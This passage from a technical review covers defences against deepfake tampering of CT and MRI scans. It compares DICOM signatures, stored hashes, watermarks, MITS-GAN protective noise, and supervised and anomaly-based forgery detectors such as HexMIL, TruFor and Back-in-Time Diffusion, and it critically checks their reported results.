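| Corrected patient name | None if the signature covers only the required fields | If the signature includes the name, save a new version and sign that |
| Reformatted header | May break it, even if only the spacing or the way of writing a number changes | Check the scan on arrival and sign it again |

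Even lossless compression can lead to an invalid signature. According to the DICOM standard, some systems divide compressed image data into different fragments when they pass it on. If the scanner signed the compressed data, its signature can then fail even though every voxel is the same.

Under DICOM's procedure, before a system sends an image on, it removes any signatures that permitted format changes may have invalidated, then signs the parts it was able to verify on arrival. This keeps scans usable, but the recipient may be relying on the PACS's signature instead of the scanner's. An attacker who controls the PACS could use its key to sign altered images. The hospital should therefore keep the original scan, with the scanner's signature, on storage that nobody can overwrite.

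### Adoption since 2019

Researchers proposed signing medical images in 1995, six years before the DICOM standard included signatures. In 2019 some PACS suppliers offered signatures, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital PACS using them. In 2020 Eichelberg and colleagues reported that very few scanners could sign images. According to them, hospitals did not ask for signatures because most of their equipment could not use them, and manufacturers did not add the feature because hospitals did not ask for it.

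Evidence from 2026 is thin, but it suggests that little has changed. RT Medical's *deepfake xrays fool radiologists ai* (2026), a vendor's blog post, describes DICOM signatures as "still sparsely adopted". RSNA's press release on the deepfake X-ray study lists signatures made at capture among the recommended solutions, which suggests that scanners do not yet routinely make them.

Free tools already exist, so a lack of software does not explain the delay. OFFIS's *SiCreatorProfile Class Reference*, for example, documents support for Creator signatures in the DCMTK toolkit. It is harder to get scanners, archives and viewers from different companies to work together, and to manage the keys for all of them.

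The 2026c edition of DICOM still permits new signatures with the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, although researchers have produced pairs of different files that share a hash under each. Such a pair is most useful to an attacker who can prepare a file before it is signed, so the weakness does not make every old signature worthless. There is no good reason to use either function for new scans, since the same edition permits SHA-256.

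In March 2026, Zhang, Ge and colleagues from DICOM's security group presented a draft revision, *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*. It proposes new kinds of signature that exclude MD5 and SHA-1 and require RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. It would also replace the current certificate format, which dates from 1993. Most certificate authorities and software no longer support that format, so a hospital that followed the present rules exactly might have trouble obtaining certificates.

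The draft adds signatures based on elliptic curves, which provide security similar to that of RSA with much shorter keys. A large quantum computer could break both. Zhang and colleagues leave open how DICOM should add signatures that resist quantum computers.

Under the draft, a product could support the new signatures but be unable to check old ones, so a hospital that already has signed scans would need to ask for support for both. DICOM's *releasenotes 2026c* (2026) does not list the draft or the 2025 change proposal among the changes to image definitions, so current products may not follow them.

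### Records of where an image came from

A provenance record shows who made an image and what has happened to it since. DICOM's signatures can supply much of this record. Suppose a scanner signs a CT at 9:00, a technician approves it at 9:05, and the PACS saves and signs a version with a corrected surname at 10:00. At 11:00 the radiologist signs a report that includes the hash of every slice. If an archived slice matches the scanner's signature but not the hash in the report, the radiologist's copy was different, and investigators can look for a change made on the way to the viewer. If the slice matches neither, someone probably altered it in the archive later.

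The record of changes to a scan is incomplete if any product that handles the scan fails to write to it. If one old server discards signatures, for example, investigators cannot tell which changes happened there. According to RT Medical, few hospitals use signatures or blockchain-based image tracking. A blockchain would make past entries hard to alter, but it would not fill in missing ones.

The RSNA release calls for signatures that are linked to the technologist and attached automatically. These would help investigators find out who was logged in, but would not show that the technologist looked at the image. If the hospital wants evidence of approval, the technologist has to approve each examination deliberately.

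### Starting before the scanners can sign

A hospital can sign images from its existing scanners. Eichelberg and colleagues describe a 2003 proposal by Kroll and colleagues to put a small computer between the scanner and the archive. The computer receives each image, signs it and sends it on. Like the encryption gateways for old scanners, it cannot protect images from changes made before they reach it.

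An even simpler measure is to calculate a hash of each image on arrival and store it on a separate system that PACS administrators cannot change. An ordinary hash stored beside the image would not protect against tampering, because anyone who changes the image could also replace the hash. This measure requires no changes to the scanner or viewer. A program can compare the archive with the stored hashes every night and alert staff to differences. The radiologist may already have read an altered scan by then, but the hospital would find out within a day instead of years later or never.

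Signatures take up little space. A 3,072-bit RSA signature is 384 bytes, so even with a certificate in every file, signing a 600-slice chest CT would add only about 1 MB to a scan of about 315 MB. Most of the cost of signing is in staff time, supplier support and testing.

### Watermarks

A watermark is information hidden in the image itself, usually as a faint pattern of noise that software can read. Eichelberg and colleagues think its main advantage over a signature is that it is harder to remove. Watermarks fall into three broad types, which suit different purposes.

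A **fragile** watermark breaks when the image changes. For example, software could divide a slice into small blocks and hide a code for each block in the last binary digit of its voxel values, which changes each value by at most one unit. If someone adds a nodule, the codes in those blocks no longer match, so the software can locate the altered area. Lossy compression would usually break the codes everywhere.

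A **robust** watermark survives compression and other modest changes, so it is useful for showing which hospital or scanner an image came from, but it is poor evidence that nobody tampered with the image. CT-GAN changes only a small part of a scan, so a robust watermark spread across the image could survive the addition of a tumour. Software that treated the watermark as proof of integrity would then accept the altered scan.

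A **reversible** watermark can be removed to recover the exact original. One method hides binary digits in pairs of neighbouring voxels. Suppose two voxels have values of 105 and 102. Their average, rounded down, is 103, and their difference is 3. To hide a 1, the software doubles the difference and adds 1, which makes 7, and changes the voxels to 107 and 100. Their rounded average is still 103. When the mark is read, the difference of 7 is odd, so the hidden digit is 1. The software subtracts 1 and halves the result to get the original difference of 3, then uses it with the average to restore 105 and 102. An ordinary viewer does not do this, so anyone who opens the watermarked file in one sees the changed values. The restored image no longer carries the mark.

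The main medical objection to watermarking is that it reduces image quality. Eichelberg and colleagues write that this loss is usually unacceptable, and that most proposals therefore confine the watermark to the background. But software cannot reliably identify the medically important region in every type of image. A watermark in the background also cannot reveal a change in the lung unless it contains a hash or similar code calculated from the lung.

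Watermarks can also cause problems for diagnostic software. If many of the cancer scans in a training collection have a watermark and the healthy ones do not, a neural network may learn to recognise the watermark instead of the cancer. It could then score very well on scans from that collection but poorly on scans from another hospital.

Watermarks also have no common standard, and many need a secret that both the sender and the recipient know. Every viewer that checks the mark would then hold the secret, so an attacker who took over one viewer could put a valid mark on altered scans. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues found no medical device or product that used watermarks. RSNA nevertheless recommended invisible watermarks, among other measures, in 2026.

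### Noise meant to spoil later tampering

*MITS-GAN* (Pasqualino, Guarnera and colleagues, 2024) adds faint noise to a CT scan before anyone can attack it. The noise is in effect an adversarial perturbation against the attacker's model, meant to make CT-GAN produce visible flaws if someone later uses it on that scan.

One network adds the noise to each slice. During training, a copy of CT-GAN alters the protected slice, and the network learns to make the altered area differ as much as possible from the protected slice. A discriminator compares protected slices with originals, so the network also learns to keep the noise hard to notice.

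The researchers used 888 lung CTs, reserving a fifth for testing, and compared their method with TAFIM, a similar defence for photographs of faces. The table gives scores for the small square that CT-GAN alters, all measured against the original scan.

| Measure | MITS-GAN | TAFIM |
|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity after protection (1 is identical) | 0.992 | 0.972 |
| Structural similarity after tampering | 0.740 | 0.866 |
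| Perceptual difference after protection (0 is identical) | 0.372 | 0.342 |
| Perceptual difference after tampering | 0.591 | 0.346 |

Tampering damaged the MITS-GAN squares more, as the researchers intended. But even a new tumour that looks entirely real makes a square less like the original. The published tables have no scores for CT-GAN on unprotected scans, so they do not show how much of the difference came from the protection. MITS-GAN also aims to be imperceptible, yet the third row shows that protection alone changed the square noticeably on a measure designed to reflect human vision, and slightly more than TAFIM did.

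The evaluation used similarity scores and example images, not readings by radiologists, so it does not show whether a doctor would notice the spoiled tumour or whether the noise would affect the diagnosis of real disease. CT-GAN was the only generator tested, so the results may not apply to diffusion models. Pasqualino and colleagues list trials with hospitals as future work.

They also suggest adding the noise after the scan as a background process, since it does not have to happen in real time. That would save computing power at the scanner but leave the scan unprotected in the meantime, possibly until after the radiologist had read it. Adding the noise would also invalidate any signature the scanner had already made.

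### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What a successful check shows | Can it locate the change? | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately stored hash | The file is the one the hospital recorded | Usually to the slice | A store that attackers cannot edit |
| Scanner signature | The signed parts have not changed since someone with the key signed them | Usually to the slice | Support in scanners and viewers, and key management |
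| Certified timestamp | The signature existed by a certain time | No | An outside service and periodic renewal |
| Fragile watermark | The marked image has not changed | Often to a small block | Altered voxels and no common standard |
| Robust watermark | The image probably came from a certain source | No | Can survive tampering |
| Reversible watermark | The mark is intact, and the original values are recoverable | Depends on the design | Special software to restore the image |
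| MITS-GAN | Nothing, because there is no check | Only if the damage is visible | Altered voxels and little testing |

Scanner signatures are the best choice for a hospital buying equipment, because they leave the image untouched and any compatible viewer can check them. The contract should require SHA-256 or a stronger hash, a clear list of signed fields, and a viewer that warns about missing or invalid signatures. Until that equipment arrives, separately stored hashes are the cheapest protection a hospital can add by itself.

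## Detectors trained on examples of tampering

A forensic detector examines the image itself, so a hospital can use it on scans that signatures and hashes do not protect. Most published detectors are supervised, meaning researchers train them on images labelled as authentic or tampered.

### Learning from labelled images

A supervised detector is usually a neural network that takes in an image and produces a number p between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that someone has tampered with the image. For each training image, software calculates how wrong the estimate is:

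loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The label y is 1 for a tampered image and 0 for an authentic one, so one half of the formula is always zero. With natural logarithms, a tampered image with a score of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, while one with a score of 0.2 has a loss of 1.61. Training adjusts the network in small steps to reduce the average loss. The researchers then test the network on images they held back from training.

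The formula doesn't define tampering, so the network can use any feature that separates the two groups of images. That feature may be a trace the generator left in the noise, or an accident of how researchers assembled the collection, such as using a different scanner for the tampered images. A network can also memorise its training images, a problem called overfitting.

Solaiyappan and Wen encountered overfitting in 2021, when researchers had little data besides the 100 scans from the CT-GAN study. A standard network called ResNet50, trained on whole slices, correctly classified 99% of its training images but only 56% of new ones. Cropping each slice to the area around the tumour raised the accuracy of five deep networks to between 63% and 71%. Adding shifted, flipped and rotated copies of the crops raised it to between 95% and 99%.

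Those near-perfect figures are now mainly of historical interest because the researchers took the tumour's position from the records of the attack. A hospital could crop around every visible nodule to look for injections, but it cannot crop around a nodule that an attacker has erased. Solaiyappan and Wen acknowledge this limit.

### Finding a few thousand altered voxels

In M3Dsynth, the large set of altered lung CTs by Zingarini and colleagues, each generator replaced a cube 16 millimetres wide. If voxels were one-millimetre cubes, that would be 4,096 of the 157 million voxels in a 600-slice chest CT, or about one in 38,000. Even a slice through the middle of the cube would be 99.9% authentic. If the scan is labelled "tampered" only as a whole, the network must learn which tiny part the label refers to.

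Shrinking the image makes tampering harder to detect. Many networks take images about 224 pixels wide. Reducing a 512-pixel slice to that size leaves the altered patch only 7 pixels across and averages away much of the fine noise that might reveal it.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoided both problems in *GAN-based medical image small region forgery detection via a two-stage cascade framework* by examining each slice through a window 32 points wide. They used CT-GAN to make 3,540 new edits, then compared networks given whole slices with networks given one small piece at a time.

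| Network | Accuracy on whole slices | Accuracy with small pieces |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 56.0% | 68.5% |
| Xception | 59.1% | 71.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues' own | 65.8% | 93.5% |

In the method's second stage, the scores for the pieces form a heatmap of the slice, and another program uses the heatmap's pattern to classify the slice. Separate detectors for the two kinds of edit reached 96.7% on removals and 90.0% on injections. Radiologists in the open CT-GAN trial instead did worse on removals, which misled them in 87% of readings, compared with 60% for injections. A network generates the lung tissue that replaces an erased nodule, so the tissue can carry traces of tampering even though it looks ordinary to a person.

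The 93.5% is probably too high, because Zhang and colleagues took five neighbouring slices from each edit and divided them at random between training and testing, so the network may have trained on near-copies of its test images. On six complete tampered scans that they had kept separate, it flagged 318 of the 566 altered slices, or 56%. That can still be enough to find an edit, since an edit crosses many slices. In two authentic scans, it wrongly flagged one slice out of 658. Elsewhere, its false alarms included folds in clothing and calcified muscle. The researchers also write that it does worse on images from generators missing from its training data, but they give no figures.

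### What M3Dsynth showed

M3Dsynth contains 8,577 altered scans, enough to properly test detectors on generators they had not been trained on. One patient's scan can appear in many altered versions, so Zingarini and colleagues split the collection by patient to prevent a detector from scoring well just by recognising someone's anatomy. They used 488 patients for training, 100 for validation and 150 for testing.

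Zingarini and colleagues began with a detector of ordinary synthetic pictures. It was almost perfect on pictures from the generator it had trained on, but its accuracy on M3Dsynth was between 44.5% and 52.0%, no better than guessing. After retraining on altered scans from one M3Dsynth generator, it reached 91.6% to 99.5%, including on scans from the two generators left out of training, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell to about 50%. The researchers gave the detector the position of each edit in advance, so the experiment does not show whether it could find an edit in a complete scan.

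For that harder task they compared six methods, again training each on one generator at a time. They used authentic scans to set each detector's threshold so that its false alarm rate was 1%. TruFor, a forgery detector for ordinary photographs, analyses the visible image together with a pattern of noise. After retraining, it did slightly better than the others. The table shows its detection rates.

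| Trained on | Tested on Pix2Pix | Tested on CycleGAN | Tested on diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2Pix | 100% | 95.9% | 99.9% |
| CycleGAN | 97.8% | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| Diffusion model | 97.0% | 89.1% | 99.6% |

Other methods performed much worse on edits from a generator they hadn't been trained on. After training on the diffusion model's edits, Xception detected 96.9% of that model's edits but only 37.8% of CycleGAN's.

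Results also depended heavily on the threshold. ManTraNet, another general forgery detector, caught 87% to 100% of the tampered scans when its threshold was set for a 1% false alarm rate, but its accuracy was only 53% to 57% at the standard threshold of 0.5. A hospital that kept the default threshold could therefore get almost useless results from a good detector.

The three generators may also be less independent than they seem. Zingarini and colleagues used the same procedure for all three to cut out the cube, rescale it and blend it back in. A detector that recognised traces of that procedure would appear to generalise to a new generator.

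### HexMIL, from patches to a whole scan

Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *HexMIL*, introduced a detector in August 2026 that deals with small edits by deciding which parts of a scan deserve the most weight. It uses multiple instance learning, a method for training on groups of items when only the group as a whole has a label. A scan passes through it as follows:

1. Software cuts each slice into overlapping patches 64 points wide. A slice of 512 by 512 points gives 225 of them.
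2. A neural network converts each patch into a list of 512 numbers that describe its texture and structure.
3. An attention step gives every patch a weight, and the weighted average of the lists becomes the description of the slice.
4. A second attention step does the same for a block of 32 consecutive slices, using each slice's position in the block as well as its description.
5. A final layer converts the result into a probability of tampering. A longer scan is a series of such blocks, and its score is the highest score of any block.

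Both attention steps are "gated". For patches, the formula is:

aₙ = exp(sₙ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where sₙ = w · [tanh(V hₙ) ⊙ σ(U hₙ)]

hₙ is the list of numbers for patch n, and aₙ is the weight it receives. Training sets the values of w, V and U. The tanh part gives each feature a value between −1 and 1. The σ part, called the gate, gives it a second value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two values for each feature. A gate value near 0 almost removes a feature, however strong it is. The products, weighted by w, add up to the patch's score sₙ. The exponentials exaggerate differences between scores, and the division makes the weights add up to 1.

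If one patch in a slice scores 8 and the other 224 score 0, the suspicious patch gets a weight of 2,981 / 3,205, or 93%, because exp(8) is about 2,981 and exp(0) is 1. In a plain average its weight would be 0.4%, and the authentic tissue would determine almost all of the result.

Multiplying each patch's weight by its slice's weight gives a 3D heatmap, which software uses to draw a box around the suspected edit. The heatmap shows which tissue influenced the score most, but not what was wrong with that tissue.

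Pontorno and colleagues first train the part of HexMIL that handles patches, then freeze it and train the part that handles slices. They stress that HexMIL needs no outlines of the altered regions, although it uses the recorded position of each nodule to label slices as tampered or authentic. Doing without outlines is a smaller advantage here than in other fields, because researchers who make tampered scans already know which voxels they changed.

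Taking the highest block score makes false alarms more likely on long scans. A 600-slice CT has 19 blocks, counting the incomplete one at the end. If each authentic block had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, about 17% of authentic scans of this length would be flagged. An edit on the boundary between two blocks may also be harder to detect, because each block contains only part of it.

### HexMIL on unseen generators

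Pontorno and colleagues used four sources of tampered scans: the three M3Dsynth generators and the original CT-GAN set. They trained each detector on one source and tested it on the other three, for 12 pairings in all. HexMIL's average AUC was 92.0 out of 100, against 82.9 for ManTraNet, the next best. HexMIL's AUC fell to 86.7 without the slices' positions, and to 74.9 when plain averages also replaced both attention steps.

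HexMIL trained on scans from M3Dsynth's Pix2Pix generator scored 99.3 on scans from the diffusion model but only 88.4 on the original CT-GAN scans, even though the Pix2Pix generator has the same design as CT-GAN. Across all the pairings of training and test sets, HexMIL averaged 95.9 when both sets came from M3Dsynth and 88.1 when one was the CT-GAN set. The small size of the CT-GAN set may explain some of the gap. But the pattern also suggests that the way a team prepares its altered scans can affect detection as much as the type of generator does, and a real attacker would use their own procedure.

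HexMIL's localisation overlap was 42.4%, compared with 38.1% for the next best method. Overlap is the size of the region shared by the detector's box and the true edit, divided by the size of the total region they cover. Two boxes of equal size would score 42.4% if about 60% of each lay inside the other. The strongest point of the heatmap was inside the edit in 70.6% of cases. This localisation is usually good enough to direct a radiologist to the right area, but not to outline what changed.

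A detector can classify scans well and still produce a poor heatmap. With self-attention, which mixes information between patches, the AUC rose slightly to 93.5 but the overlap fell to 1.6%.

### Two very different results for TruFor

TruFor detected 89% to 100% of tampered scans in the M3Dsynth benchmark, but its average AUC in the HexMIL study was only 80.3. Half of the HexMIL pairings involve the CT-GAN set, which the M3Dsynth benchmark did not use, and TruFor did particularly badly on those pairings. Without them, its average AUC is still only about 84.

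The two studies' different measures cannot explain the gap. The AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share of tampered scans caught against the false alarm rate, and this curve never falls as the false alarm rate rises. If a detector catches 95.9% of tampered scans at a 1% false alarm rate, it catches at least that share over the remaining 99% of the curve's width, so the AUC must be at least 95.9 × 0.99, or 94.9. The table shows this comparison for five pairings that both teams tested.

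| Trained on | Tested on | Lowest AUC consistent with the M3Dsynth benchmark | AUC in the HexMIL study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2Pix | CycleGAN | 94.9 | 84.0 |
| Pix2Pix | Diffusion model | 98.9 | 84.9 |
| CycleGAN | Pix2Pix | 96.8 | 83.4 |
| CycleGAN | Diffusion model | 97.1 | 82.0 |
| Diffusion model | Pix2Pix | 96.0 | 90.4 |

The test protocols also look similar. Both teams separated patients and used each scan's highest slice score as its overall score. They may have tested on different patients, but that alone seems unlikely to have lowered TruFor's result by more than ten points.

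Differences in training are the most likely cause. Zingarini and colleagues started from TruFor's existing weights and trained it with maps of the altered voxels as well as labels. Pontorno and colleagues write that they trained every competing method with its official code, but do not state which labels TruFor received. Davide Cozzolino and Luisa Verdoliva, who helped develop both M3Dsynth and TruFor, probably also knew how to get good results from TruFor. TruFor's localisation scores support this explanation. Its average overlap over the six pairings within M3Dsynth was 63% in the earlier study and 36% in the later one, although the teams may have calculated it differently.

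HexMIL has therefore not been shown to beat a well-trained TruFor. Over those six pairings, TruFor's results in the M3Dsynth benchmark imply an average AUC of at least 95.3, practically the same as HexMIL's 95.9. Pontorno and colleagues do not report a detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate, which would be more useful to a hospital than the AUC. To find out which detector is better, someone would have to train both with the same labels and test them on the same patients.

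*Enhancing tumor deepfake detection in MRI scans using adversarial feature fusion ensembles* (Ali, Basha and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for brain MRI that combines the scores of two models, giving more weight to the one that did better in validation. This ensemble caught 83 of 91 tampered scans and wrongly flagged 9 of 116 authentic ones, an accuracy of 91.8%. By the same arithmetic, its AUC must be at least 84, but the paper reports about 80. The paper also gives two different totals for the tampered scans, 604 and 654. These figures are too inconsistent to justify buying the detector, though ensembles may well be useful.

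### Locating an edit before explaining it

Most detectors give a score without a reason. The detector in *MedForge* (March 2026) is a vision-language model that gives the position of the suspected edit and describes the evidence before it gives a verdict. It handles only 2D images. The *MedForge* collection contains 30,000 authentic images (chest X-rays, brain MRI images and photographs of the retina), 30,000 images with an added lesion and 30,000 with a lesion removed.

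The researchers first trained the model to imitate written explanations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced these from doctors' guidelines and the known position of each edit. The model then practised on 10,000 more images and received a reward for a correct verdict, for the required format, and for drawing a box that covered the edit. The reward for the box depended on this fraction:

coverage = area of the edit inside the box / total area of the edit

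A box around the entire image would have perfect coverage, so the reward does not discourage boxes that are too large. Among the forgeries the detector caught, the average overlap was 31.6%, and half had an overlap of about 25% or less. The detector often marked roughly the right area but did not outline the edit closely.

The detector was 99.2% accurate when its training data included all ten editing models. When the researchers left out four of them, accuracy fell to 93.9%, still well above that of the other detectors they tried. But the test images came from all ten models, so most of the forgeries were made by models included in the training data. If the detector did as well as before on those six, it caught only about 87% of the edits from the other four. The false alarm rate also rose, from under 1% to about 7%.

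The researchers also tested the detector on four outside collections, where its accuracy ranged from 90.7% to 99.6%. Two of these had no authentic images, so they added X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, which also supplied the authentic X-rays in the training data. The detector may have done well on those two collections partly because it recognised the source.

Locating and explaining the edit did not make detection more accurate; a version that gave only a verdict scored 99.4%. But these steps let a person check the reasoning against a marked part of the image. Another AI model rated the explanations 90.2 out of 100, but only 53.9 when the location step was removed. Two human raters gave the complete system 72.7 and preferred the explanations from two general-purpose Qwen models. Those models classified only 53% to 56% of the images in the main test correctly, so a persuasive explanation is weak evidence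 that the verdict is correct.

These results may not hold for CT volumes. The edits in *MedForge* covered 4% to 6% of the image on average, at least ten times the share of a slice that CT-GAN changes.

### Detectors of wholly synthetic scans

Two recent collections are mainly for detecting synthetic images, which differs from detecting tampering because the traces can be anywhere in the picture. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2025) presents MedForensics, a collection of 116,000 2D images of six types. Half of the images come from twelve generators. The paper's detector had an average accuracy of 91.6%, and 92.7% on CT. Its accuracy was 86.6% on retina images from a generator it wasn't trained on, and a few labelled examples from that generator added 2.1 percentage points without retraining.

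Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CTForensics*, trained a detector on CT slices from one generator and tested it on slices from ten. Its average accuracy was 96.0%. Eight of the ten test sets are wholly synthetic. The other two contain local tumour edits, and accuracy on them was lower, at 89.8% and 91.1%. Those two come from the test data for Back-in-Time Diffusion, a detector that learns from authentic scans.

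The detector, which had never trained on a local edit, may have achieved this strong result by picking up differences in scanners or processing between collections. All the authentic slices came from one collection, CT-RATE, while the tampered ones came from elsewhere. The detector also shrinks each slice to 128 points across, which would leave a 16-point edit in a standard slice only 4 points wide. A fairer test would use authentic slices from the same source as the tampered ones.

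### Lungs from one collection

The CT-GAN scans, M3Dsynth and the edits by Zhang, Huang and colleagues all start from scans in LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of lung CTs. LIDC-IDRI dates from 2011 and has 1,018 scans of 1,010 patients. Even the best evidence on tampered CT volumes therefore covers one part of the body and scanners that are now at least 15 years old.

Differences between scanners matter most for false alarms, because a threshold that flags 1% of authentic scans in LIDC-IDRI could flag many more at a hospital whose scanners produce different noise. According to Pontorno and colleagues, HexMIL has not been tested on scans from other hospitals, other scanning protocols, other organs or MRI.

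The edits are also limited, and most of those in M3Dsynth only resize an existing nodule. M3Dsynth's generators date from 2023 or earlier, and neither M3Dsynth nor the HexMIL study includes the newer diffusion systems that place nodules directly in full-size scans. Zingarini and colleagues left deliberate attempts to fool the detectors to future research.

A hospital can measure a detector's false alarm rate using only its own authentic scans. Measuring the detection rate is harder because it requires realistic edits to scans from the hospital's own machines. None of these studies tested a detector that way.

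## Detectors that learn from authentic scans or scanner traces

A detector trained on known fakes may fail when an attacker uses a different generator. NPR, for example, detects patterns that generators leave when they enlarge an image. Pontorno and colleagues trained it on edits from M3Dsynth's diffusion model, and it scored an AUC of 90.4 out of 100 on edits made with Pix2Pix. When they swapped the training and test generators, the AUC was 64.9. A hospital cannot know in advance how well the detector would perform against a real attack.

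An anomaly detector learns what authentic scans look like and flags whatever differs from them. Researchers call this approach unsupervised because the training needs no labelled fakes. A hospital already has thousands of authentic scans to train on, and in principle the detector could catch edits by generators that do not exist yet. However, it could also flag an authentic scan that looks unusual because of a new scanner, a metal implant or a rare disease.

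### Why camera fingerprints fail on CT

Investigators can often tell which camera took a photograph because no two image sensors are exactly alike. Some pixels respond slightly more strongly to light than others, which leaves a faint, fixed pattern called photo response non-uniformity (PRNU). According to *Combining PRNU and noiseprint for robust and efficient device source identification* (2020), the pattern is unique to each device, stable over time and present in every image the device takes. The usual model is:

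I = I⁰ + I⁰K + Θ

I is the recorded image, I⁰ is the true image, K is the sensor's pattern and Θ is all other noise. If K is 0.02 at some pixel, a true brightness of 100 becomes 102 and a true brightness of 200 becomes 204, before other noise. To estimate K, software removes the noise from many photographs, subtracts each cleaned version from its original and averages what is left. Averaging cancels most of the random noise and leaves the fixed pattern. If someone later replaces part of a photograph, the sensor's pattern will usually be missing there.

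This works because each point in a photograph comes from roughly one spot on the sensor. A CT scanner instead computes each voxel from X-ray measurements at many angles. A simplified version of the classic method, filtered back projection, is:

μ(x, y) ≈ (π/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(x cos θᵢ + y sin θᵢ)

Here μ is the absorption at a point in the slice, N is the number of angles, and qᵢ is the filtered set of measurements at angle θᵢ. The expression in brackets identifies the ray that passed through the point. With 1,000 angles, each voxel combines 1,000 measurements from many parts of the detector, and each part of the detector affects many voxels. A detector element that reads too high therefore typically leaves a faint ring or arc, rather than the bright dot it would leave in a photograph.

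Mirsky and colleagues tried a published PRNU method on their tampered CT scans and found that it did not work without adaptation, but they reported no scores. They attributed the failure to the reconstruction, which alters the noise pattern. They add that methods that detect inconsistent compression are of little use because medical scans are usually not compressed.

Flat X-rays are closer to photographs because the machine does not combine views from many angles. In *Identification of digital radiography image source based on digital radiography pattern noise*, Duan, Coatrieux and Shu (2014) adapted the camera method to identify which system produced a digital X-ray.

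### Recognising a CT scanner by its noise

Reconstruction changes a CT scanner's noise but does not remove every trace of the machine. Kharboutly, Puech and colleagues (2014), in *CT-Scanner Identification Based on Sensor Noise Analysis*, used the camera method on slices from two Siemens scanners and one from General Electric. They averaged the noise from 120 slices per scanner to make a reference pattern for each, then compared the noise in each remaining slice with all three patterns. The closest match was the correct scanner for 95.5% and 97% of slices from the two Siemens scanners and 95% of slices from the General Electric scanner.

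These figures are probably too optimistic. The reference and test slices came from the same eight volumes. These showed test objects or a skull, whose outlines were still visible in the reference patterns, so the software may partly have recognised the object instead of the scanner. All the scans also used nearly the same settings. A follow-up, *Improving sensor noise analysis for CT-Scanner identification*, used 40 volumes and gave each position in the slice its own weight, but still included only three scanners.

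Reconstruction software can help to identify a scanner. *Computed tomography image origin identification based on original sensor pattern noise*, published in 2016, describes two kinds of fingerprint, one from the X-ray detectors and one from how reconstruction changes the detectors' noise. This makes it more likely that a new reconstruction setting would change a scanner's fingerprint even if its hardware stayed the same.

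A scanner fingerprint could expose a scan that came from a different machine than the one named in its header, for instance because someone swapped in another patient's images. It is much less useful against CT-GAN, since nearly all of a tampered slice still has the original scanner's noise. Kharboutly and colleagues left identifying the scanner from separate parts of an image to future work.

### How Back-in-Time Diffusion works

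Grabovski, Yasur and colleagues (2024), in *Back-in-Time Diffusion*, describe an anomaly detector built specifically for tampered CT and MRI. Yisroel Mirsky, the lead author of the CT-GAN study, is also a member of this team. The detector works as follows:

1. The developers train a diffusion model using only authentic scans.
2. The detector takes a suspect image and adds no noise to it.
3. The model nevertheless treats the image as noisy and performs one denoising step.
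4. The detector subtracts the result from the suspect image. The larger the difference, the more suspicious the image.

In the notation of a standard diffusion model:

x′ = (x − b·ε(x)) / a

anomaly score = size of (x − x′)

x is the suspect image, x′ the image after one step, and ε(x) the model's estimate of the noise. The numbers a and b depend on the size of the step. For a small step a is very close to 1, so the difference is roughly b·ε(x). The score therefore mostly reflects how much noise the model estimates in an image to which nobody added any. Generated tissue can disturb the natural background noise of a scan, which makes this estimate larger.

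Some detectors of ordinary synthetic pictures are based on the opposite assumption. *Time Step Generating* (2024) describes one of them, DIRE, which relies on diffusion models reconstructing generated images more accurately than authentic ones. The two assumptions do not necessarily conflict, because DIRE uses a full reconstruction, while Back-in-Time Diffusion uses a single step by a model trained on authentic scans. But a large difference between an image and the model's output does not always indicate a fake, so developers have to check whether images from each new kind of generator show larger or smaller differences than authentic ones.

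### Results for injection and removal

Grabovski and colleagues tested the detector on CT scans altered with CT-GAN, and on CT and breast MRI scans altered with Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator. The table shows the detector's AUC, out of 100, after one denoising step.

| Altered scans | Injection | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| CT, CT-GAN | 81 | 55 |
| CT, Stable Diffusion | 91 | 86 |
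| Breast MRI, Stable Diffusion | 99 | 98 |

In the paper's abstract, the average score for injection is 90, compared with 79 for earlier unsupervised detectors, and the average for removal is 96, compared with 91. The injection average matches the table, but the removal average cannot include the CT-GAN scans, because the detector scored 55 on those and even perfect scores on the other two sets would give an average of only 85. Without the CT-GAN scans, the removal scores in the table average 92, still below 96.

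Pontorno and colleagues later wrote that Back-in-Time Diffusion detects injections well but struggles with removals, because the new tissue is statistically close to healthy tissue. They did not test the detector in their own comparison. Their description is correct for removals by CT-GAN, where the detector's score of 55 is little better than guessing, a problem Grabovski and colleagues acknowledge. It does not hold for removals by Stable Diffusion, because the detector did well on those.

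The explanation is also incomplete, because Stable Diffusion fills the gap with healthy-looking tissue too, yet the detector usually recognised its removals. CT-GAN's removals also contain traces, since the supervised detector by Zhang, Huang and colleagues did well on them. More likely, a single denoising step does not pick up those traces. Grabovski and colleagues report that every other method they tried also had difficulty with these scans. A hospital therefore should not rely on an unsupervised detector alone to find erased tumours.

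More denoising steps generally made the results worse. After ten steps, the AUC for removals by Stable Diffusion fell from 86 to 62 on CT and from 98 to 69 on MRI. For injections on MRI, it fell from 99 to about 40 after a hundred steps, so the detector tended to rate authentic scans as more suspicious than tampered ones. Grabovski and colleagues suggest that repeated steps erase the tumour but also destroy detail around it, especially in dense breast tissue.

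Larger injected tumours were easier to detect on CT but slightly harder on MRI. On MRI, Stable Diffusion tended to alter more of the image when the area to fill was larger, which left less authentic tissue for comparison.

The detector examined small patches around a location the researchers already knew, so the results do not measure how well it would search a complete scan. In one analysis, they set the false alarm rate at 10%. At that rate, searching an authentic slice divided into 100 patches would raise about ten false alarms.

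### The K-Space Signature

An MRI scanner measures how strongly the image contains coarse and fine wave patterns in each direction, and this raw data is called k-space. Low frequencies contain the broad shapes, while high frequencies contain edges, fine detail and much of the noise. A Fourier transform converts k-space into a picture, and its inverse converts a picture back into frequencies.

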